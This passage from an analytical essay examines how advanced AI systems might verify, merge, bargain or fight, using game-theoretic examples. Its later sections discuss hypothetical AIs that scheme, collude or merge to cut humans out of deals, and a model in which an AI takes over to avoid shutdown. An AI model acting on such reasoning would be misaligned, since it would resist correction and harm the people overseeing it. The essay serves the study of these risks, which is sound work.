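Each would also have to confirm that the other had handed over everything and shut down. If A transferred its resources first, B could keep its own and attack. They could reduce this risk by programming the successor to act for A alone if B failed to transfer, and for B alone if A failed. A hidden copy or a secret stock of chips would be much harder to guard against. Suppose that a successful cheat takes all 100 and a detected one gets nothing. A, which gets 58 from the deal, will be honest if the chance of detection is above 42 per cent. B gets only 42, so it has less to lose by cheating and needs closer monitoring, with a chance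 of detection above 58 per cent.

If existing systems could read each other's code, they might cooperate without merging. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The researchers designed programs that use mathematical logic to reason about each other's code. These programs can cooperate even when their code differs, and they never cooperate with a program that betrays them. The result depends on each program seeing the code that its opponent really runs, so the systems would still need a way to verify that code.

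### Combining two goals

Even if A and B could verify everything, they would still need a rule for combining their goals. Dai had proposed a weighted average, but in September 2008 he posted *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, which gave two counterexamples to it.

In one example, an AI wants at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples. A successor that gave the two goals equal weight would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if only slightly. The AI with the other goal would therefore refuse to merge, although it might have accepted a coin toss.

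In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe. Its contents are worth 3 to each of them, and trying a combination costs 2. Each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 from trying its own. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 from trying either one, and leave the safe shut.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what parties with different beliefs should want from a shared agent. They looked for Pareto-optimal policies, which can't be changed to give one party more without giving another less, by each party's own estimate.

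In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. Neither cares about the colour, but they can in effect bet on it by having the robot give all of a red cake to Alice and all of a green one to Bob. Each then expects 27.

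A robot that gives their interests fixed weights can't match this result. It gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two-thirds, gives it to Bob if her weight is below one-third, and cuts it in half if her weight is in between. Critch and Russell proved that an optimal policy must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs and shift the weights as evidence arrives:

Current weight ∝ starting weight × probability that the party's original beliefs gave to what has been observed

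Suppose A and B start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and something happens that A had thought 20 per cent likely and B 80 per cent likely. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.12 and 0.32, which rescale to new weights of 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. If A and B had held the same beliefs, their weights would never have changed. An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi covers that case.

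The shift can be extreme. If B gave each of ten successive observations twice the probability that A did, A's weight would fall from 60 per cent to about 0.15 per cent. The merger of near equals would then have become a takeover by B, and A would have agreed to it in advance because it expected B to lose influence.

Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. AI systems that could examine each other's evidence might come to agree, and their weights would then hardly move. Critch and Russell were also writing about people, companies or states that share an AI, and hoped that better terms would persuade nations to share one instead of racing to build their own. A nation that lost the implicit bet would still exist and might try to back out, whereas a full merger would leave no separate loser that could back out.

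### The reaction of a third system

Suppose C, with a strength of 50, learns that A and B, with strengths of 60 and 40, are about to merge. C could break up an alliance between them by offering one of them better terms, but after a merger it would face a single opponent with a strength of 100, with no member to lure away. In Walt's terms, the merged system may therefore be more threatening than an alliance of the same size. C has reason to look for other partners, or to attack before the merger is complete, as in Benson and Smith's model of alliances.

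The gains from avoiding war might instead bring C into the merger. Suppose the three have 150 between them, a war would destroy 30, and C has a one in three chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 40 to C and 80 to the merged system, so any deal that gives C between 40 and 70 is better for both than war.

Dai expected mergers to continue until one system was left, but he also saw how they might stop at two. Minds that can't physically merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, with a trusted third party checking the result. Once only two blocs remained, there might be no third party to do the checking, which would leave a bipolar system.

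### How AI systems differ from states

Copying could produce very large groups that act as a single player. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman argues that if human minds could be copied as software, competition would favour groups of copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Genewein and colleagues think advanced AI might form huge collectives of similar members, or a market of very different specialists. The collectives would resemble a few great powers, and the specialists would be more like small parties that can keep changing partners.

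Copying might also let a conquered system survive as a hidden backup, so AI systems may have less reason than states to fear conquest. But a rival that knows this will find it harder to believe a system's promise to shut down.

AI systems with shared origins might side with each other whatever the balance of power. Walt found that ideology mattered less to states than a common enemy, but two copies of a model could have identical aims, which no two governments have ever had. Copies might also be rivals, for example if each were instructed to make money for a different owner.

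Most arguments for merging assume that an AI has an explicit goal that others can read and combine with their own. Today's models are neural networks, and researchers can't reliably read a goal from the billions of numbers inside them. Future systems might be easier to read, and the readable ones could have an advantage because others could trust their promises. But if anyone can edit a system's goals, defeat becomes more dangerous, because the winner could make the loser work for it.

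An AI system can't promise much if its owner can retrain it tomorrow. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't. If merging brings a large advantage, competition would then favour the AI systems that people control least. This is a serious drawback of human control, but it arises only if people allow uncontrolled systems to acquire power.

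While owners remain in control, their AI systems will mostly side with them, but might also help them make peace. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that rival powers could give AI systems control of weapons and have them enforce an agreement indefinitely, which no human institution can guarantee. This would work only if the AI systems could construct such a deal and people trusted them. Rendall and colleagues note that binding commitments would also create opportunities for coercion. A state could, for instance, bind itself to carry out a threat.

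### Humans as ally and target

Humans could be a valuable partner while they control chips, electricity and the law. Suppose AI system A has 45 per cent of all power, AI system B has 35 and humans have 20. B and the humans form the smallest winning coalition, and balancing theory also predicts that they will combine against A. But once A is gone, B will be stronger than its human allies, who will need some way to hold it to the deal. If A and B merge instead, they have 80 per cent and don't need the humans.

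An AI system would also have to trust the humans. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers paying AIs to help make later systems safe, even though those AIs might secretly pursue their own goals. People would set aside a donation for a foundation that served the AI's interests, and let the AI spend part of it as they confirmed it was keeping its side of the deal. Most of the money would stay invested in escrow until people could judge the AI's conduct in retrospect, so the AI would have to rely on them to keep their promise for a long time.

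Being able to shut an AI down protects humans, but it also gives the AI a reason to attack them. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a reward at each step and values each reward at 99 per cent of the one before. If humans have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down at each step, cooperating is worth about 50 steps' reward. Taking over is worth 99, minus whatever the AI loses in the conflict, so the AI does better by taking over unless it would lose more than about 49 steps' reward. Saklakov proves that there is no stable peace if the AI loses nothing by attacking, since humans who understand this will try to shut it down first.

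In his model, a takeover always succeeds. If it worked only half the time and failure meant shutdown, a takeover would be worth less than 50 even without any other losses, and the AI would do better to cooperate. The AI would also have no reason to attack if humans could promise never to shut it down, but keeping that promise would leave them defenceless if the AI's aims changed.

Bargaining protects the weak only while they keep some power. If humans took B's place in the earlier example, with a 40 per cent chance of winning, they could insist on at least 32 of the 100. With a 5 per cent chance, they could insist on only 4. Even if they were certain to lose, a rival might offer them up to 20 to avoid the destruction a war would cause. If they could neither win nor do any damage, the rival would have no reason to offer them anything.

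The economist Robin Hanson hoped that law could protect people who had little left to offer. He compared them to retirees choosing a country to live in, who need its inhabitants to respect property rights. If AI systems used the same laws among themselves as they did with people, they would have a reason to preserve those laws. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* replies that AI systems that merged would no longer need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Rivals can also agree on rules that leave out the weak. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on how they would claim territory in Africa, and no African state took part.

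*Should AIs Be Encouraged to Cooperate* proposes making the first transformative AIs more willing to negotiate with one another, so that they don't destroy their rivals pre-emptively. This could spare humans a devastating war, but it could also make it easier for the AIs to agree on a deal that leaves humans worse off. Much would then depend on what the AIs wanted. If B cared about people and entered a merger with a weight of 42 per cent, the successor would have some reason to protect people even when they had nothing left to bargain with.
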